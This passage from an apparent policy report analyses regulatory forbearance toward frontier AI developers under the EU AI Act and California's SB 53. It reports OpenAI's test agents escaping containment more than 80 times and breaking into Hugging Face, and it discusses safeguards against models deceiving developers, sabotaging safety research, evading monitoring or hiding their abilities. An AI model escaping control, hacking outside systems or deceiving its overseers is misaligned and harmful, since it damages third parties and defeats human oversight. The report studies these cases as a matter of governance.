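General EU law gives complainants limited help. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets people sue an EU institution for failing to act, but only over a measure that would be addressed to them or would directly and individually concern them. Complainants would struggle to show this when the measure is a fine on somebody else. In competition cases, the EU courts have required the Commission to examine complaints carefully and give reasons for rejecting them, while leaving it free to set priorities. Complainants under the AI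 Act might seek similar treatment, but it is unsettled whether they are entitled to it.

Without an equivalent of the Dutch neighbour's court challenge or the American citizen suit, the Commission could decline to act on a breach of the rules for AI models with little risk that a judge would review its decision.

### Forbearance or responsive regulation

The Commission's record since August 2026 looks more like the early stages of responsive regulation than forbearance. It started with dialogue, then sent formal demands to companies that had ignored its informal questions and to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had volunteered documents it found inadequate. The spokesman also warned companies about recalls, the harshest sanction available.

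Forbearance requires a known breach, and no one has established one either. The Commission may still be trying to find out what happened, and it may conclude that the research exemption protects both companies. Four months without a fine is also not unusual. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph.

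Still, the Commission has so far only asked questions and issued warnings. Christoph warned in May that if the first dialogues produced vague, non-binding assurances, providers would conclude that the AI Office was reluctant to confront them.

Draft procedural rules would let the Commission wait without losing the power to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission would have five years to impose one, and that each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The threat of a fine would therefore remain during a long investigation, but officials could also postpone an awkward decision for years while describing the case as open.

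The best evidence would be a record of what officials had concluded when they decided whether to act. Suppose a provider's reply shows that it tested a powerful agent with internet access and never assessed the risk of a break-out, and officials conclude that this breached the Act. Giving the provider three months to change its procedures and then fining it for failing to do so would be responsive regulation, whereas filing the reply and doing nothing more would be forbearance. Outsiders would see no difference between the two for the first three months.

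Comparing cases across companies would also help. If the AI Office is lenient only toward providers that correct their mistakes, its leniency depends on their conduct, as in Scholz's repeated game. If it is lenient toward signatories whatever they do, or drops cases after complaints from Washington, favouritism or political pressure is the more likely explanation. Outsiders could judge this only if the Commission published the commitments it accepts and its reasons for closing cases.

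Anyone can already check compliance with one duty, because providers must publish summaries of their models' training content. A company that received a request in August may still have published no summary for a model it released after 2 August 2025. If the Commission has confirmed that the summary is missing and takes no further step, that would be forbearance.

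## California's SB 53, the alleged breaches and the state's response

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, which the European Commission was still examining. The state relied on older laws rather than SB 53, the statute for frontier AI developers that it has had since January. SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own safety promises, and a watchdog group had already twice accused OpenAI of doing so.

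### What SB 53 makes unlawful

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumed systemic risk. The bill's main duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

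SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

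The legislature let developers decide what to promise in their safety frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. No other part of SB 53 requires that test. If the company releases a model in March without it, the company breaks the law, even if the model is harmless. The same release would be lawful if the company had dropped the promise in February and published the new framework, with its reasons for the change, within 30 days.

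SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework and the results of those assessments. The developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

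Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers but nobody is hurt, the developer may have no duty to report it under SB 53.

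The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025) sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so a company whose systems an AI agent has entered cannot enforce SB 53 itself, whereas a polluter's neighbours can enforce the Clean Air Act. Employees who work on the risks SB 53 covers can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation.

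### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it decided to take precautions because it could not rule this out.

Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

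OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. A note in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

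The dispute is largely about what the framework meant. OpenAI monitored how its own staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate as a formal safeguard against the risks of internal use. If the framework required such safeguards for every model with High cyber capability, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

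OpenAI's reading also has a weakness, because the company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its internal experts' judgement. It treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to require more safeguards, although it had treated doubt about cyber capability as a reason for caution. The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. Those testers were experts using the model as a tool, so this doesn't prove that the model could work alone for that long, but it makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain.

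The company's openness about the ambiguity may only partly help it. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so the state could sue over an honest misreading, though a court might set a low penalty.

A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing California's AI safety laws, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office may have asked OpenAI for documents, accepted the company's reading of the framework, or never looked into the matter, so its silence does not prove forbearance. It may also have lacked the expertise to judge. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes the Attorney General's plans to hire an AI expert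 and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

The same safeguards came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. The incident shows that the risk those safeguards address was real, but it involved experimental models, so it cannot show whether OpenAI broke its framework in February.

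### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements such as those of SB 53. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will give the model a tier from one to three for each kind, and each tier calls for particular precautions.

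Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found none of these tiers in the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group argued that OpenAI had failed to follow rules it had chosen for itself.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated the models under the older Preparedness Framework and had given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the May document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

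OpenAI could therefore argue in its defence that it did the promised assessments under another name. This defence is weakest for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so OpenAI may have no equivalent result to cite.

Outsiders can check this allegation more easily than the one from February, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. But OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, in which case it may have broken the duty to publish summaries of its assessments. If it assigned none, it may have failed to follow its framework. The Attorney General could find out which happened by demanding OpenAI's internal records.

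The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. The maximum would be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counts separately for each release. Gallagher doubts that penalties on this scale deter a company valued at $730 billion.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has separate documents for its safety policy and its legal duties. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a legally binding compliance framework that Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy. She expects other companies to do the same, because a law that penalises broken promises gives developers a reason to promise less. She also quotes a contrary view from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set the standards themselves.

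The Attorney General was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident when Fortune reported the September allegation. His office has not expressly tied any of the steps it has since announced to the missing tiers. It could have questioned OpenAI about them without the public knowing. SB 53 also exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, state officials must publish yearly summaries of the incident and employee reports, but without naming companies.

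### From a negotiated agreement to a lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's Attorney General oversees charities' assets, so Bonta had leverage when the company wanted to restructure. After a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI had agreed to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California.

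OpenAI's binding agreement with Bonta required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The state could therefore ask for specific precautions instead of waiting for OpenAI to volunteer them in a framework. But this approach depended on OpenAI needing something from Bonta, and the agreement does not bind other developers.

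The agreement also needs enforcement. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to revisit it and examine whether the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is keeping its commitments. The coalition's request is not evidence that the agreement has been breached.

By early September 2026 Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said his office was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry complied with California law.

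On 16 November the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a poorly secured environment. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

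According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control or specify how many of these incidents affected outsiders. It lists several other serious incidents, but the total could also include brief lapses that harmed nobody. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which suggests that the rest were comparable.

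The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta wanted details of every incident the company knew about. If the claim is true, it weakens the case for leniency, because Bonta could not check whether OpenAI was correcting its mistakes.

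OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Some evidence supports the second point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. The Midas Project has also accused OpenAI's rivals of breaking their frameworks. In February 2026, for example, it questioned whether Google had published the risk evaluations its framework required for a much-improved version of its Deep Think system. Google replied that an earlier evaluation applied and that it had done additional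 safety tests.

It is not a legal defence that other companies failed in the same way, and Bonta may have started with OpenAI because its agents did the most visible harm. But if his office also knew of a clear violation by another company and took no action, that company would be benefiting from forbearance.

### Why the state sued under older laws

The complaint's caption, which lists the laws behind the suit, cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. When the California Attorney General's office sued the television service Sling TV over privacy, the caption of its *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited both the state's privacy statute and the Unfair Competition Law. This suggests that Bonta is not seeking SB 53's own penalties in the OpenAI case, although one comparison is weak evidence.

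SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. That law bans unlawful business practices, and the state can prove one by showing that a company broke another statute, so a failure to follow a safety framework could qualify. The complaint's introduction makes a similar allegation, that OpenAI ignored its internal policies, but it does not mention SB 53.

SB 53 lets the Attorney General recover money for a violation, but it does not provide for a court order requiring a developer to change how it tests models. Bonta wants such an order, and the older laws allow one. If his main aim is to prevent another break-out, this is probably the best explanation for his choice of the older laws.

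Larger penalties are a less certain motive. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single breach. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI misled, the theoretical maximum for a million customers would be $2.5 billion.

SB 53 also fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. It contains no general duty to test models safely, and its definition of a critical safety incident may exclude a break-in that injured nobody. To win under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework. Public nuisance law lets the state argue directly that the testing endangered the public. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about safety even if they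 don't concern catastrophic risk.

Bonta may also have wanted to avoid basing a major case on a statute less than a year old. OpenAI would probably dispute the meaning of its frameworks, as it did in February, and the judge would have few earlier rulings to rely on. Federal law also takes precedence over SB 53. The White House proposed in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill is still before Congress. If a federal statute displaced SB 53, a claim under a general consumer law might survive, depending on the statute's wording.

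None of these explanations requires forbearance. The state is seeking penalties and a court order against OpenAI, so it is not tolerating the conduct behind the Hugging Face attack. Choosing one law over another is ordinary enforcement discretion. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws, so using one law did not require Bonta to give up the other.

The lawsuit may leave the Midas Project's two allegations unresolved. A court could decide whether OpenAI's test environment was a public nuisance without considering whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards or whether GPT-6 Astra should have had a risk tier. If Bonta's office has concluded that OpenAI broke SB 53 in either case and has decided not to act, that is forbearance, even though the office is suing the company over something else.

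California generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state, compared with four years under the Unfair Competition Law. If the one-year limit applies to SB 53, the Attorney General's time to seek a penalty over the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex could run out in February 2027, unless OpenAI agrees to extend it. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to explain a decision not to sue, so the public may never learn whether he found no breach or found one and chose not to sue.

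## When forbearance worked and when it failed in the older cases

Enforcement of the AI laws is too recent to judge by its results, but the five older regimes have run long enough to compare. Officials often practised forbearance differently within one regime, so the table sometimes lists two answers for the same regime.

| Regime | Written and public | Conditional on conduct | Limited in time | Harm visible early and reversible | Outsiders able to force enforcement | Tolerated firms gaining over compliant rivals | Enforcement able to resume at bearable cost | Outcome |
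|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch coffeeshops | Yes | Yes, shop by shop | No | Mostly at the counter, not in the supply chain | Unclear | Little, as nobody could sell legally | Yes, against single shops | Stable shops, criminal supply |
| US cannabis | Yes | Partly, through state rules | No | Shops visible, health effects slower | No | Yes, over firms that obeyed the ban | In law yes, in practice hardly | Federal ban largely lapsed |
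| Dutch permits | Toleration decisions yes, Volendam no | Toleration decisions yes, Volendam no | Usually, but nitrogen deadline extended | Fire risk hidden, nitrogen damage slow | Yes, through the courts | Yes for cafés, less clear for nitrogen farms | Yes for cafés, very costly for farms | Two disasters, farms still waiting |
| US pollution | Yes | Strongly under escalating fines, weakly in 2020 | Only the 2020 policy | Only while plants keep testing | Yes, through citizen suits | Yes, unless the EPA recovers the savings | Yes | Good with escalation, doubtful in 2020 |
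| US savings and loans, and banks | Partly, as accounting hid breaches | Rarely for S&Ls, yes for farm banks | No for S&Ls, seven years for farm banks | No | No | Yes, through higher deposit rates | No, once the insurance fund ran short | Heavy losses at S&Ls, better elsewhere |

The table has more conditions than regimes, and several conditions usually occurred together, so it cannot be used to determine which of them caused an outcome. The savings and loan associations (S&Ls) fared worst, and nearly every condition was unfavorable to them. Comparing cases that were alike in most respects provides better evidence. For example, the S&Ls and the savings banks both held the same kind of old mortgages when interest rates rose.

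### Harm that officials can see in time

Regulators can most safely tolerate small harms that people notice every day. If a coffeeshop advertises or draws rowdy crowds, neighbours and police see it at once and the mayor can close the shop. But an insolvent S&L looked like any other, so it could lose money on property loans for years before its depositors or the taxpayer noticed.

Officials' own decisions partly determine whether they can learn that their leniency is doing harm. US regulators at first made the farm banks record their losses promptly, whereas the S&Ls' regulator allowed accounting that hid losses. The municipality of Edam-Volendam also gave up a means of detecting harm by having no fire-safety inspectors for its cafés, as did the EPA when it waived pollution tests in 2020.

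Knowing about violations early does not help if nobody can afford to act on them. Dutch officials know which farms lack nitrogen permits and roughly what each one emits, but they have found no cheap way to bring those farms within the law. Simpson and van Rooij summarise a study by van Wingerde and colleagues of two heavily polluting Dutch plants, the Hoogovens steelworks (later Tata Steel) and DuPont's fluorochemical factory (later Chemours). The study found that, over six decades, dealings between the companies and their regulators helped the pollution persist and come to seem normal. The companies and regulators had different information, they designed rules together, and the country depended economically on the industry.

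Two cases fit the pattern badly. The large US banks that had lent to Latin America delayed recording their losses but survived, and the debtor countries bore most of the harm. Dutch coffeeshops are easy to watch, but cannabis use among Dutch adolescents began to rise steeply only about seven years after the toleration guidelines. If the shops caused part of that rise, inspecting them daily would not have revealed it.

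### Leniency that a firm can lose

The FDIC gave paper capital only to well-run savings banks and watched them closely. The S&Ls also received paper capital, but their regulator required much less of them. Most of the savings banks needed no further help, while most of the insolvent S&Ls failed to recover. The FDIC's conditions may explain only part of this difference, because it also had enough money to close hopeless cases.

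*The Desirability of Forgiveness in Regulatory Enforcement* presents a model that supports the FDIC's approach. In the model, a regulator should forgive a breach if it has strong enough evidence that the firm tried hard to comply. Forgiveness lets the regulator monitor the firm less often. The regulator therefore has to collect information about the firm's efforts as well as whether the firm met the standard.

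Written conditions are not enough to make forbearance work. Dutch coffeeshops broke the advertising ban when the authorities seldom enforced it. The EPA's 2020 policy also set conditions, but none of them concerned a plant's past record.

In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered favourable settlements to municipal bond issuers and their underwriters if they reported their own past failures to inform investors. Maffett, Samuels and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Leniency on Compliance*, found that underwriters widely accepted the offer but most issuers did not, although their violations were visible in public records. Afterwards, issuers' compliance with the duty to keep investors informed fell by 9 per cent relative to a group of issuers that disclosed voluntarily. Most leniency policies have no such comparison group. Issuers may have learned from the offer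 how weak enforcement was.

After the same offer, official statements for new bonds became less likely to contain false claims about past compliance, which suggests that the offer improved the underwriters' work. Municipal issuers are public bodies, so companies might react differently. Still, the result fits the view that an offer of leniency does little good if those who ignore it face no consequences.

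Leniency can also encourage violations by those who accept it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer model this effect in *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). In their model, a company run for its shareholders reports a violation only if reporting is more profitable than staying silent, so the authorities have to offer a reduced penalty. But the reduced penalty also makes committing the violation more profitable. The company may then do more harm before it reports, even if reporting ends the violation sooner.

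A simplified version uses the imaginary paint factory, whose owner saves b = €200,000 by breaking the rule and faces a fine of F = €1 million if caught. Suppose the agency charges f to an owner who reports the breach. With a probability of detection p, the owner prefers reporting to silence only if f ≤ pF. The breach earns the owner nothing only if f ≥ b. Both hold only when

b ≤ f ≤ pF.

If p is 50 per cent, pF is €500,000, and any charge between €200,000 and €500,000 works. If p is 15 per cent, pF is only €150,000. The owner will then report only if the charge is €150,000 or less, which leaves a profit of at least €50,000. A regulator can therefore attract reports without rewarding deliberate breaches only if it could have deterred the breach without the offer.

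This calculation supports the EPA's practice of recovering what a firm saved even when it waives the rest of the penalty. It applies less well to accidental violations, such as forgetting to file a form, since nobody commits them for profit. Admati and her co-authors prefer mandatory monitoring, whistleblower programmes and audited reports, which raise the chance of detection without making misconduct more attractive.

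Withdrawing leniency can also provoke resistance. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, hypothesises that tit-for-tat enforcement is more likely to succeed if regulators can keep the law and people's moral views aligned. A farmer in the nitrogen case who had followed the government's programme would probably regard a fine as unjust, whatever conditions the province had attached to its leniency.

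### Deadlines and the size of the tolerated group

The cases don't clearly show that leniency turns out better with an end date than without one. Coffeeshops have operated under toleration for fifty years with no end date. The nitrogen farms had an end date, and parliament extended it by three years when it arrived. The EPA's 2020 policy ended after about five months, as laboratories and offices reopened. A deadline seems to help if firms can fix the problem by then. Otherwise, officials have to choose between extending the deadline and imposing a penalty they already considered too harsh.

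The size of the tolerated group seems to matter more. In *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021) argue that officials gain power over the people they spare when they can resume full enforcement at will. A Dutch mayor has this power over a single coffeeshop. By 2018 the US Justice Department had largely lost it over state-licensed cannabis, and the S&Ls' regulator lost it when its insurance fund could not pay for closures.

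Resuming enforcement is harder once people have relied on its absence. Price argues in *Reliance on Nonenforcement* that federal marijuana and immigration policies in effect invited many people with little legal knowledge to take serious risks based on assurances that did not bind the government. Van der Heijden (2022) notes in *Regulatory failure*, a review of academic research, that regulators who let violations pass may also find it hard to act later because other firms will point to the earlier leniency.

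The farm banks show that the number of firms is a poor measure of a group's size. The 301 participating banks together held only about $13 billion in assets, a small fraction of what the insolvent S&Ls held in 1982. The insurer could probably have borne the cost of closing every bank in the programme, so the regulators' threat to do so remained believable even after political pressure had made them relax the entry conditions.

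### What happens to firms that obey

The S&L case is the clearest example of forbearance harming competitors. Insolvent S&Ls paid savers more interest and charged borrowers less. In *The Cost of Buying Time*, Thomson (1993) argues that this squeezed competitors' profits and pushed some weak but solvent institutions into insolvency. He also cites an estimate that the insolvent S&Ls' lending contributed to losses of $124 billion to $150 billion from excess commercial building. Tolerated Dutch coffeeshops put little pressure on law-abiding firms, because nobody could sell cannabis legally until 2023.

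Investors' reactions suggest how much leniency can be worth to a firm. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the main US law against bribing foreign officials. According to a study reported by Rubenfeld (2025), listed companies that had previously been targets of enforcement gained an average of $160 million more in market value that day than investors would normally have expected. Those still under investigation had the largest unexpected returns. A rival that had spent money on preventing bribery received no such gain.

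Publication and access to the courts don't distinguish the cases where forbearance worked from those where it failed. The coffeeshop guidelines, the cannabis memos and the EPA's 2020 policy were all public, but they had very different results. In the Netherlands, neighbours could ask a court to make the authorities act, but that right was of little use to people in Volendam who did not know that the café lacked safe exits.

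Publication also makes favouritism easier to detect. *Administrative Forbearance* compares quiet non-enforcement with an express legal power to lift a duty, and suggests that the express power could often replace the quiet method. One concern about the quiet method is that it allows "underground" policymaking that escapes the usual checks on an agency.

### Disasters are easier to notice than successes

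Any list of forbearance cases probably overrepresents failures. Official inquiries studied the Enschede explosion and the Volendam fire, but no one investigates a tolerated factory that gets its permit six months later and harms nobody. Schauer, in *Modeling Tolerance*, points out that decisions to intervene can also be mistaken, but a business that closed because of needless enforcement rarely gets a public inquiry.

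This bias also works in the other direction. When harm is rare and severe, forbearance looks too safe before a disaster and perhaps too dangerous after one. Most Dutch buildings that needed a fire-safety licence lacked one before the Volendam fire, and hardly any of them suffered a disaster. Apart from Volendam, fires in bars and restaurants killed fewer than one person a year on average. An official who looked only at the years before the fire would have judged the lack of enforcement harmless.

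Disasters also change enforcement. Wallach, reviewing a book on regulatory capture, writes that US mine-safety laws tend to follow accidents that make the news. In the same book, Gordon and Hafer call the regulator's behaviour "conditional forbearance" because it shifts with the political mood. If accidents become rarer after a crackdown, stricter enforcement may be the reason, but a better year is likely to follow an unusually bad one anyway.

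Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing firms before they know the outcome. DeGennaro and Thomson did so with 952 S&Ls that failed to meet capital standards at the end of 1979 and were still operating a year later. By July 1992 the government had closed 362 of them. According to Thomson, even after adjusting for the time value of money, closing these late cost more than twice what it would have cost to deal with all 952 in 1980, including those that recovered.

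Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*, criticise studies that looked only at failed S&Ls, since these leave out the gambles that succeeded. They add that the gains from a recovery go mainly to the owners, while the insurer pays for the failures. On that view, forbearance can be a bad deal for taxpayers even when the survival rate is high, so counting the survivors matters, but perhaps less than defenders of forbearance hope.

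Not everyone agrees that delay was costly. Kane and Yu report that the economists George Benston and Mike Carhill concluded from 1985 to 1989 data that forbearance had paid off for taxpayers, because many troubled S&Ls chose not to take excessive risks. Part of the disagreement may come from the study starting in 1985. Lawrence White thought that by 1986 it was too late to reduce the losses by much. The case against waiting is therefore stronger for the early 1980s than for the last years of the crisis.

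### What strict enforcement would have done

Van der Heijden observes that the public and the press ask regulators who claim a success what they are comparing it with, but seldom ask this about an alleged failure. The question is hard to answer for forbearance. Dewey and colleagues note that a researcher has to show both that firms broke the law and that officials chose not to act, and that the enforcement agency often holds the best data on both.

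Experts can even disagree about whether forbearance took place. In *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, Kelemen and Pavone use case statistics and interviews to argue that the European Commission began to prefer dialogue to enforcing EU law against member states, because it feared losing governments' support for its proposals. *The Watchdog is Still Watching* (Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli, 2022) questions whether the Commission had relaxed its approach.

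Tax authorities have sometimes solved the problem by assigning enforcement at random. *Hard versus Soft Intervention* (2026) compares 1,974 randomised audits of firms with 8,000 information letters. The audits quickly and significantly raised the payroll tax firms paid, while the letters had a weaker effect. This suggests that letters are a poor substitute for audits, although the experiments did not test the toleration of a known breach.

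None of the five older regimes had an experiment of this quality. The Dutch government did not randomly choose the municipalities for its trial of legal cannabis supply, and the pandemic complicates every study of the EPA's 2020 policy. There is no good comparison for US cannabis, because strict enforcement everywhere was never possible. The realistic alternative was a few more prosecutions, which might have slowed the industry's growth or merely made it less open.

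Neither objection weakens the case for continued monitoring, which does not depend on how often forbearance fails. A regulator that is lenient toward a polluter and also waives the tests will not find out soon enough to change course if the leniency is failing. Nor do the objections weaken the case for keeping the tolerated group small. Whatever earlier strictness would have achieved, officials found that they could not afford to close the S&Ls and that prosecuting the cannabis industry was impractical.

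The objections leave somewhat more doubt about whether leniency should depend on a firm's conduct. The savings banks, the bond issuers and the simulation of escalating EPA fines all suggest that it should, and each involves some comparison with a different policy, but none is a clean test. The danger of sparing a firm that has nothing left to lose is better established. It follows from the owner's incentives, and the study of 952 S&Ls found heavy costs even after counting the firms that survived, though the size of those costs is still disputed.

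Nobody has counted the cases where forbearance worked without attracting notice, so the evidence does not show how often it fails. Five regimes are also too few to establish whether an end date, publication or a right to go to court improves the outcome on its own.

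## Which frontier AI duties could bear forbearance

A regulator can be more lenient about some duties than others. Failing to publish a training summary and failing to secure a model can both breach the EU's AI Act. The developer can fix the first by publishing the summary late, but it can't get a model back once it is stolen. The table compares five duties that developers have under the Act, SB 53 or the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to follow.

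| Duty | A typical breach | When it shows | Can the developer undo the harm? | Gain over a rival that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing documents | No training summary for a new model | At once, if the document should be public | Mostly, by filing late | Small |
| Reporting incidents | Silence about a serious incident | Perhaps never | Not for people whom a prompt warning would have protected | Less bad publicity and scrutiny |
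| Following its own safety framework | Release without a promised outside test | At once if the results should be public, otherwise only in internal records | Only if the late test finds no danger | A few weeks and the cost of the test |
| Securing and containing models | Testing a dangerous agent with internet access | Often only after a theft or break-out | Rarely | Faster, cheaper testing |
| Reducing risk before release | A model on sale with weak safeguards | Within days or after many months | Partly, if the developer hosts the model itself | Earlier sales |

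### Paperwork and incident reports

Late or faulty paperwork is the least risky violation for a regulator to tolerate. If a small developer publishes its training summary three weeks late, nobody is hurt, the public can see that it is missing, and the developer gains almost nothing over a rival that filed on time. A reminder will usually fix the problem with less work than a formal case.

But regulators also use documents to find more serious breaches. When the EPA excused missed pollution tests in 2020, it became harder to tell which plants were exceeding their limits. Similarly, if a developer never sends California its summary of the risks from internal use, the state has little idea what the developer's unreleased models can do. California, New York and Illinois have all built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*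 (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A state that takes this approach has few other rules to rely on, so it can forgive a developer for reporting late but not for withholding the information.

When a developer fails to report an incident, the regulator can be lenient about the incident itself, which may encourage other developers to come forward. But leniency about the failure to report leaves a developer that hid an incident better off than one that reported it and faced an inquiry. Failures to report are also hard to detect, since the regulator often has to wait for a victim, an employee or a journalist to speak up.

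Developers can honestly overlook incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. SB 53 allows for this by starting its 15-day reporting deadline only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that misses the deadline therefore knew what had happened, and its best excuse is that it doubted whether the incident met the legal definition.

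Such doubts are common because the definitions differ. The EU counts an incident as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's definition, which New York has adopted, also covers some deception by a model that only increases the risk of a catastrophe. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing so in AI. If an agent leaves its test environment and engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers, the developer probably has no duty to report this under EU or California law. If so, staying silent is not a violation that regulators could choose to tolerate, and they will hear about the incident only if the developer chooses to tell them.

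### Promises in safety frameworks

Regulators often choose not to enforce a rule because it fits a case badly. That reason is weak for a safety framework, because the developer wrote the commitments and could have removed a useless one before releasing the model.

The better argument for leniency is that penalizing broken promises gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer promised three outside tests before release but completed only two because the third laboratory was running late. A regulator could reasonably accept this if the developer told it in advance and completed the last test a month later. If the developer had said nothing and the regulator had noticed the gap in the system card, forbearance would let the developer keep the good publicity from a promise it had broken.

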